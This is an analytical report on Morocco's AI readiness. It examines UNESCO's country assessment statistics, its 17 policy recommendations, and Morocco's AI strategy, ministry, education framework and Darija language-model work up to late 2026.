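The only sizeable public programme for AI research in recent years was Al Khawarizmi, which began in 2019 with 50 million dirhams (about 5 million US dollars) and funded projects on practical uses of AI in particular sectors. That amount can support many university projects, but it would fund few if researchers had to buy large amounts of computing power.

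Moroccan researchers nevertheless publish much more on AI than they used to. The OECD counted 1,123 publications in 2022, up from a baseline of 89. UNESCO's summary dates that baseline to 2012, but its chapter on research gives 89 as the figure for 2012 to 2017. The summary's date is more plausible, and would mean that annual output grew almost 13-fold in a decade. If 89 is instead the total for six years, the average was only about 15 a year and growth was far steeper. But AI research was booming worldwide, and the count does not measure the papers' quality.

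Teaching has expanded as well. UNESCO cites a list of about 36 master's and engineering programmes in AI and related fields, and two public schools specialise in AI and digital technology. Courses on AI ethics, the philosophy of technology or digital anthropology are rare, so students can apparently learn to build a hiring system without studying how such systems discriminate. One exception is the engineering school in Oujda, which has included applied ethics since 2004. The scarcity of ethics courses is one of the few findings in the statistics and course surveys that directly concern the subject of the Recommendation.

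### Jobs and investment

A 2020 finance ministry study estimated that 34.8% of Moroccan jobs had a high probability of being automated over about the next fifteen years. UNESCO repeats the figure and recommends retraining. It also cites an OECD estimate that automation threatens 14% of jobs in OECD countries.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on whether researchers rate whole occupations or the separate tasks within them, since most jobs include something that is hard to automate. They therefore don't establish that Moroccan workers face more than twice the risk. A high probability of automation is also different from a forecast of unemployment, because an employer may keep the worker if machines cost more, or give the worker other things to do. The study also came out before generative AI could write, translate and program well, so the jobs most at risk today may differ from those in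 the study.

Private investment in AI was scarce. According to OECD data, venture capital investment in Moroccan AI companies rose between 2020 and 2023 but remained below the levels in Tunisia and Egypt. The scale on UNESCO's chart of annual investment by sector only goes up to 5 million US dollars. With amounts this small, one or two deals can create or erase an upward trend, so the growth is weak evidence of a healthy industry.

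UNESCO also reproduces a 2022 count of companies that specialise in AI. Morocco had 126, the fifth-highest number in Africa, behind South Africa's 726 and Nigeria's 456. UNESCO is more cautious about an estimate that 56,000 companies in Africa and the Middle East would be using AI by 2022, up from 1,500 in 2018. It found no official data to confirm this, and other researchers had counted far fewer.

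### Computers and connections

Morocco's one supercomputer, at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Benguerir, is the most powerful in Africa, according to UNESCO. The summary also lists five data centres, but one of them is the supercomputing centre itself. Of the other four, three are in Casablanca and one is in Témara.

A list of data centres is not much use for judging whether a country can develop AI, because a single large centre could have more capacity than all five on the list combined. UNESCO does not say how much electricity the centres can draw, how many chips suited to AI they contain, or how long a researcher waits for time on the supercomputer.

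Internet "penetration" is another confusing measure. The summary of key indicators lists it as 103.42% at the end of 2023, and the regulator reported 106.8% that September. The regulator divides the number of subscriptions by the population, and there were 38.3 million subscriptions for about 37 million people. Someone with a mobile plan and a home connection may count twice, so the rate can exceed 100% even if some people are not online.

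UNESCO also uses the word for the share of households with a connection, which was 87.4% in 2022. It reports that 30.3 million people were online that year, but calls them internet users in one place and subscribers in another. The number of users is the most useful of the three measures for judging fairness, because it comes closest to showing who is left out.

People who have internet access may still be unable to use it well. In the 2022 Inclusive Internet Index, which covers 100 countries, Morocco ranked 52nd overall and 6th for the relevance of online content, but only 77th for readiness, which covers skills, trust and policy.

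### What nobody had measured

UNESCO found no measure of how far Moroccans trust AI. It suggests their use of online public services gives some idea of their trust in the digital world, but people also use a website when it is the only way to get a document. UNESCO points out that many people refused to install Covid-19 tracking apps because they distrusted them. An opinion survey would be a fairly cheap way to find out more.

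The government also had no figure for its spending on AI research. The budget of Al Khawarizmi is known, but AI projects can receive money from general research funds and university budgets too. Without a total, nobody can tell whether spending is rising.

There were also no data on how much companies spend on AI services. *Transformation numérique* (Ben Hayoun, 2026) reports a later World Bank finding that Moroccan firms are adopting digital tools but struggle to move on to advanced technologies. This fits the employers' complaint in the consultations that adoption was too slow, but it gives no figure for spending.

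UNESCO also has no count of how many AI specialists leave Morocco or return. It cites a 2021 study, supported by the Chinese technology company Huawei, which found a shortage of digital skills in the country, and says that the departure of young engineers and researchers may explain it. The missing count is a serious gap because Morocco is expanding its AI courses, and more graduates will do little for Moroccan companies and ministries if most of them find work in France or Canada.

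The statistics also show almost nothing about ethics. Better evidence would include the share of public AI systems tested for bias, or the number of people who have successfully challenged an automated decision. UNESCO's key indicators include neither figure, and a high rank for cybersecurity or open data does not replace them.

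## The 17 recommendations and what Morocco has done since

UNESCO's 17 recommendations touch on nearly everything a government can do about AI, but UNESCO rarely specifies who should act, by when, or with what funding. Morocco has since adopted a digital strategy and an AI roadmap, and it now has a ministry whose name includes AI. Some of these steps match the recommendations, though there is little evidence that the country report led to them.

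### Four priorities and a condition

UNESCO drew four priorities from the consultations. In education, Morocco should train AI researchers and data engineers, offer teachers further training, and help workers keep learning as their jobs change. In the economy, it should choose sectors in which to promote AI, such as agriculture, energy and health. Health is also a separate priority, because AI could speed up diagnosis and the country already has some telemedicine and electronic records. In public services, participants wanted the administration to become a model user of AI.

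The economic case is the weakest. UNESCO cites a forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030 and attributes it to McKinsey, but it comes from PwC. A worldwide total also doesn't help Morocco decide whether to start with farms or power stations.

UNESCO requires regulation, institutions and training to accompany all four priorities, as a "condition suspensive". In French law, this is a condition that must be met before an obligation takes effect. For example, a house sale may depend on the buyer getting a mortgage.

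Taken literally, the recommendation would keep AI out of Morocco's hospitals until the accompanying measures are in place. UNESCO can hardly mean this, since the measures include tasks that never end, such as monitoring AI's effects. UNESCO also doesn't specify which measures must come first or who would decide that Morocco had met the condition. In practice, the wording shows how much UNESCO cares about safeguards, but a ministry in a hurry could easily ignore it.

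### What UNESCO recommended

| Group | No. | Recommendation | Most specific proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 1 | Adapt the rules to new phenomena | Pilot data trusts, certification, transparency rules for online platforms |
| | 2 | Ensure responsible development and use | Audits, technical standards, regulatory sandboxes |
| | 3 | Monitor AI and raise awareness | A framework for assessing ethical impact |
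| | 4 | Ensure accountability for harm | Consider a liability regime for AI |
| Institutions, data and cooperation | 5 | Build on the coming digital strategy | Put its commission in charge of AI too |
| | 6 | Strengthen open data | Reusable data repositories, larger data centres |
| | 7 | Supply AI systems with good local data | Research on local languages |
| | 8 | Encourage international cooperation | Exchange good practice and harmonise rules |
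| Skills, research and partnerships | 9 | Invest in modern education | AI courses, teacher training, ethics teaching |
| | 10 | Invest in inclusive, multidisciplinary research | Public and private money for local problems |
| | 11 | Improve skills throughout life | Public campaigns and retraining |
| | 12 | Support public-private partnership | Incentives for investment in AI |
| Inclusion, health, culture and environment | 13 | Use AI for equality and watch for bias | Continuous assessment of ethical impact |
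| | 14 | Invest in digital health | Build on existing telemedicine |
| | 15 | Promote uses with high social impact | Personalised learning, predicting epidemics |
| | 16 | Develop policies on heritage and AI's environmental impact | Working groups or mandates for ministries |
| | 17 | Use AI sustainably in farming and energy | Better management of water |

### How the most concrete proposals would work

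A data trust lets people share data without losing control of it. For example, several farming cooperatives could pool their records of soil, irrigation and harvests. A trustee would decide which companies may use the records, for what purpose and at what price, and the farmers would share the income. UNESCO hopes that piloting such trusts will improve privacy and distribute the economic value of data more fairly.

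The idea of data trusts still needs legal work. UNESCO cites a 2017 review for the British government by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, which described them as a set of relationships rather than a legal entity. It also cites work on Quebec's version, which is a trust in the legal sense. It doesn't discuss which form would fit Moroccan law. Trusts also wouldn't solve the problem of inferred data, which UNESCO raises under the same recommendation. The trustee could forbid a company to use the pooled records to infer which farmers were in debt, but would have no power over a company that inferred this from data bought elsewhere.

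For certification, UNESCO points to ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI. An organisation earns the certificate by showing an auditor that it has sound procedures for tasks such as handling data and assessing social impact. This is useful, but a well-run company can still produce an inaccurate system, so a buyer would also want test results for the product itself. UNESCO's list of the standards committees in which Morocco takes part does not include SC 42, which wrote this standard.

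A regulatory sandbox would let a company test a product on real users under supervision. For example, a start-up might want to use AI to analyse phone payments so it can lend to people with no credit history. The regulator could let it lend small sums to 500 volunteers for six months without a full licence, as long as a person reviewed every refusal. At the end, the regulator would know how many borrowers had defaulted and whether the system had wrongly turned down more women than men.

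UNESCO says sandboxes usually aim to suspend certain rules for a while. Morocco has no AI law to suspend, so this would help mainly in sectors that already have strict rules, such as banking and health. Norway, one of UNESCO's examples, may be a better model. Its data protection authority doesn't exempt companies in the sandbox from any rules, but it gives them advice, which is what they need when the rules are unclear.

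In Recommendation 6, UNESCO proposes repositories in which staff collect, clean and annotate data for reuse. Morocco publishes good official statistics, but AI developers usually need thousands of individual examples in one format, with checked labels. The country already has GISRE, a platform through which public bodies exchange nearly 400,000 transactions a day. This is a good start, but GISRE only moves records between offices and can't be used to train an AI system such as a crop-disease detector.

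To fill the policy gaps on heritage and the environment, UNESCO suggests in Recommendation 16 setting up working groups, giving the ministries concerned a mandate, or both. It also calls for attention to who owns AI-generated works. The recommendation is modest and easy to carry out, but a working group might not lead to any change.

### Advice without dates, budgets or owners

None of the 17 recommendations comes with a budget, a deadline or a measure of success. Most begin with a verb such as "ensure", "encourage" or "promote". In Recommendation 8, UNESCO asks Morocco to encourage international cooperation but doesn't specify how much is enough, so the government and its critics could disagree about whether Morocco has done it. In Recommendation 5, UNESCO unusually assigns a task to a particular body, but refers to it only as a "newly created" commission and doesn't name it.

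Some of the 17 recommendations also overlap. Monitoring AI's ethical impact comes up in recommendations 2, 3 and 13, and health in both 14 and 15. More seriously, UNESCO does not rank the recommendations or settle conflicts between them. It wants larger national data centres under recommendation 6, but under recommendation 16 it warns of the water and electricity they use, noting that Microsoft used about 6.4 billion litres in 2022. Under recommendation 17 it says Moroccan agriculture uses a lot of water and hopes AI will help manage it. UNESCO asks only that infrastructure choices take sustainability into account, but a government short of water needs to know how much computing capacity is worth having.

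In UNESCO's defence, it set out to inform a strategy that the government would then write. A UN agency cannot allocate Morocco's budget, and its deadlines would have had little influence on the government. This is a good reason to leave out exact sums and dates, but a weaker one for leaving out an order of priority, rough costs or suggested indicators, which would have helped the officials who had to write the strategy.

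Recommendation 7, for instance, could have proposed that a named ministry publish 1,000 hours of transcribed speech in local languages within two years, and that developers report their error rates in each language. The government could have rejected the numbers and kept the idea. The recommendations were closer to a checklist of subjects for a roadmap than to the "holistic" roadmap that Gabriela Ramos describes in her foreword.

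### A strategy, a roadmap and some money

The government launched Digital Morocco 2030 in September 2024, with 11 billion dirhams (about 1.1 billion US dollars) for its first three years. The strategy focuses on online public services and the digital economy, with AI as a tool for both.

The digital ministry followed with a more specific plan, the "Morocco AI 2030" roadmap, and presented its latest developments on 8 September 2026, as reported in Maroc.ma's *الرباط.. تقديم أبرز مستجدات خارطة الطريق "المغرب للذكاء الاصطناعي 2030"*. The ministry said the national AI strategy was entering a new phase of implementation, so Morocco now has the strategy it lacked in 2023. According to El Khyat (2026), in *Morocco is officially entering its AI era*, the strategy's main goal is to make AI a real part of the economy, education and public services. These areas match three of UNESCO's four priorities,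 but they would also fit almost any other country's AI strategy.

Another label, "AI Made in Morocco", seems to cover much of the same work. Mokhliss (2026), in *Le Maroc pose les premières briques de son infrastructure nationale d'IA*, reported that this roadmap was beginning to produce results that same week.

The strategy aims to add 100 billion dirhams to GDP by 2030, according to Maroc.ma, while the recommendations have no numerical targets or deadlines. Digital Morocco 2030 already included the same target for the digital economy as a whole, so the two may overlap. A GDP target does not measure whether AI in Morocco is fair or safe, which were the questions behind UNESCO's assessment.

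A new financing mechanism for start-ups also fits recommendation 12. *Morocco Mobilizes MAD 2.5 Billion to Finance Digital Startups* (Daoudi, 2026) reported in September that it should raise nearly 2.5 billion dirhams. By November, *Morocco has 2.5 billion DH plan for AI startups* (El Khyat, 2026) was describing it as part of AI Made in Morocco. The sum is 50 times the budget of Al Khawarizmi, the earlier AI research programme. But the government only hopes to raise this amount, and some of it may go to start-ups that have nothing to do with AI.

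There is less evidence on the last group of recommendations. The North Africa Post's *Government Bets on AI and Digital Tools to Overhaul the Social State* reported in October 2026 on plans to use AI in social policy, which could help meet recommendations 13 to 15 if officials check the tools for bias. The 2027 finance bill mentions AI's environmental risks, but this falls well short of the policy that recommendation 16 calls for.

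### Recommendation 5: partly carried out

In Recommendation 5, UNESCO mainly wanted Morocco to find places in its digital strategy where it could add AI, and to make the commission overseeing that strategy responsible for AI as well.

Morocco has done the first part. The ministry's AI projects come under Digital Morocco 2030, so the country has avoided having separate, uncoordinated digital and AI policies.

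The government chose a different arrangement for the second part. Hespress reports that Ahmed Rahhou became minister of AI, digital transition and administrative reform in the new Mansouri government in November 2026, and that the ministry's plans include a sovereign (nationally controlled) AI platform. It is the first Moroccan ministry with AI in its title. Having one minister for both subjects achieves much of the coordination UNESCO wanted. But the health and education ministries will use AI too, and a fellow minister may find it hard to direct them. A commission could help if it has real authority over ministries. It is unclear whether the existing commission ever took on AI.

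### Recommendation 9: more training, little coordination

Recommendation 9 covers specialist courses, teacher training, and the teaching of ethics and the anthropology of science. The best evidence on it comes from Morocco's Higher Council for Education, Training and Scientific Research (CSEFRS), a state advisory body. On 14 April 2026, the council adopted its own recommendation, published as *Pour l’adoption d’un cadre national d’orientation relatif à l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026).

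The council found that universities were opening courses in AI and data science, vocational colleges were trying out AI in job simulations, and the school system had projects that analyse data to track pupils who drop out. But these efforts were scattered, and many of those involved did not clearly distinguish AI from ordinary digitisation. University research on AI also lacked coordination, and the council called for enough public and private funding to sustain it.

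Meanwhile, pupils and teachers had started using generative AI before rules were in place. The council relied partly on testimony from its own members, who include representatives of pupils, students, teachers and inspectors. That testimony is good evidence of such use but a weak basis for estimating how common it is.

CSEFRS therefore called for a national framework defining the purpose of AI in education, the conditions for using it, and who is responsible. One new national body would implement the framework and coordinate those involved, and another would research how people in education use AI. The state would approve educational software before schools adopted it, and teachers would keep the final say over teaching and assessment.

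The rules would also depend on age. Primary schools would put protection first, because children learn to read and calculate by making mistakes, and a chatbot that gives them finished answers may keep them from making any. Secondary pupils would learn how the tools work and where they fail. Universities would focus on academic honesty, and vocational colleges on adapting to changing jobs.

This is more specific than UNESCO's advice on schools, but it also lacks a budget and timetable. The council says it left them out because it does not want to take over the government's job by writing an action plan. Morocco thus has two sets of recommendations on AI in education, both of which rely on others to carry them out.

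Aïcha Ghellaa, the minister delegate for administrative reform, said in November 2026 that the ministry would continue the previous government's programme to train AI technicians, according to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement mise sur la formation, les infrastructures et la souveraineté numérique* (2026). *Morocco Plans AI Push to Transform Public Services, Support Businesses* (Naim, 2026) also lists workforce training and local research among the new government's plans.

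Morocco has partly carried out Recommendation 9. Specialist courses have grown, but teacher training lags behind. In April 2026 the council was still calling for more training and for charters to guide teachers' use of AI. Ethics courses, which would cost far less than a supercomputer, show no sign of comparable growth.

### Recommendation 7: a start on Moroccan Arabic

Most generative AI systems are trained mainly on English text. CSEFRS notes that Arabic and Amazigh, Morocco's two official languages, are weakly represented in current models, in both the amount of data and the quality of processing. Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, is even harder to process because it is mainly spoken, and people write it in Arabic or Latin letters without a standard spelling. A public-service chatbot that works only in French and formal Arabic would be least useful to the people who most need help with forms.

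Around September 2026, the digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI released the first open-source results of their partnership, which support Darija. Maroc.ma's *وزارة الانتقال الرقمي وMistral AI تطلقان حلولا للذكاء الاصطناعي تدعم الدارجة المغربية* reports that the aim is sovereign, responsible AI suited to the country's languages and culture. Rahhou's ministry also plans national language models in Arabic and Amazigh, according to Hespress.

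This is the closest match between a recommendation and a finished product, but Morocco has only partly carried out recommendation 7. UNESCO asked for representative, high-quality data as well as language research. Moroccan universities can study and adapt the tools because the software is open source, but they can't tell from that alone whose speech or writing the developers used. A system trained on young people's posts from Casablanca may do badly with an older farmer from the Rif. Error rates by region and age would help show whether the tools have this problem. For Amazigh, there is so far only evidence of a plan.

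### What happened because of the report

All of these steps came after the country report, but that is weak evidence that the report caused them. During the assessment, Morocco was already preparing Digital Morocco 2030 and had announced a plan to raise the number of graduates with digital skills from 8,000 to 22,500 by 2027. Morocco's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, which UNESCO quotes, had already recommended in 2021 that AI become a national priority within digital policy.

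Official accounts link the AI roadmap and the Darija release to national policy rather than to UNESCO's recommendations. According to Maroc.ma, the ministry presented the roadmap as part of the king's directives on investment in AI, new technologies and renewable energy. It presented the Darija release as part of Digital Morocco 2030 and AI Made in Morocco. UNESCO may still have had some influence, since governments often take advice without crediting it.

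That influence could plausibly have come through Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, digital minister from October 2024 until the change of government. She had previously led AI Movement, a Moroccan research centre that UNESCO took under its auspices in November 2023, and would have known UNESCO's work on AI ethics well. But she was also a computer scientist who specialised in AI, and hardly needed the country report to know that the subject mattered.

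CSEFRS makes the clearest official use of the country report, citing it as evidence that AI is entering education faster than institutions can regulate it. But the council describes the report as an assessment of the education system's readiness, when it covers the whole country and its discussion of education is mostly about university courses and graduates. The report supports the council's claim that rules are missing better than the claim that classroom use is growing fast.
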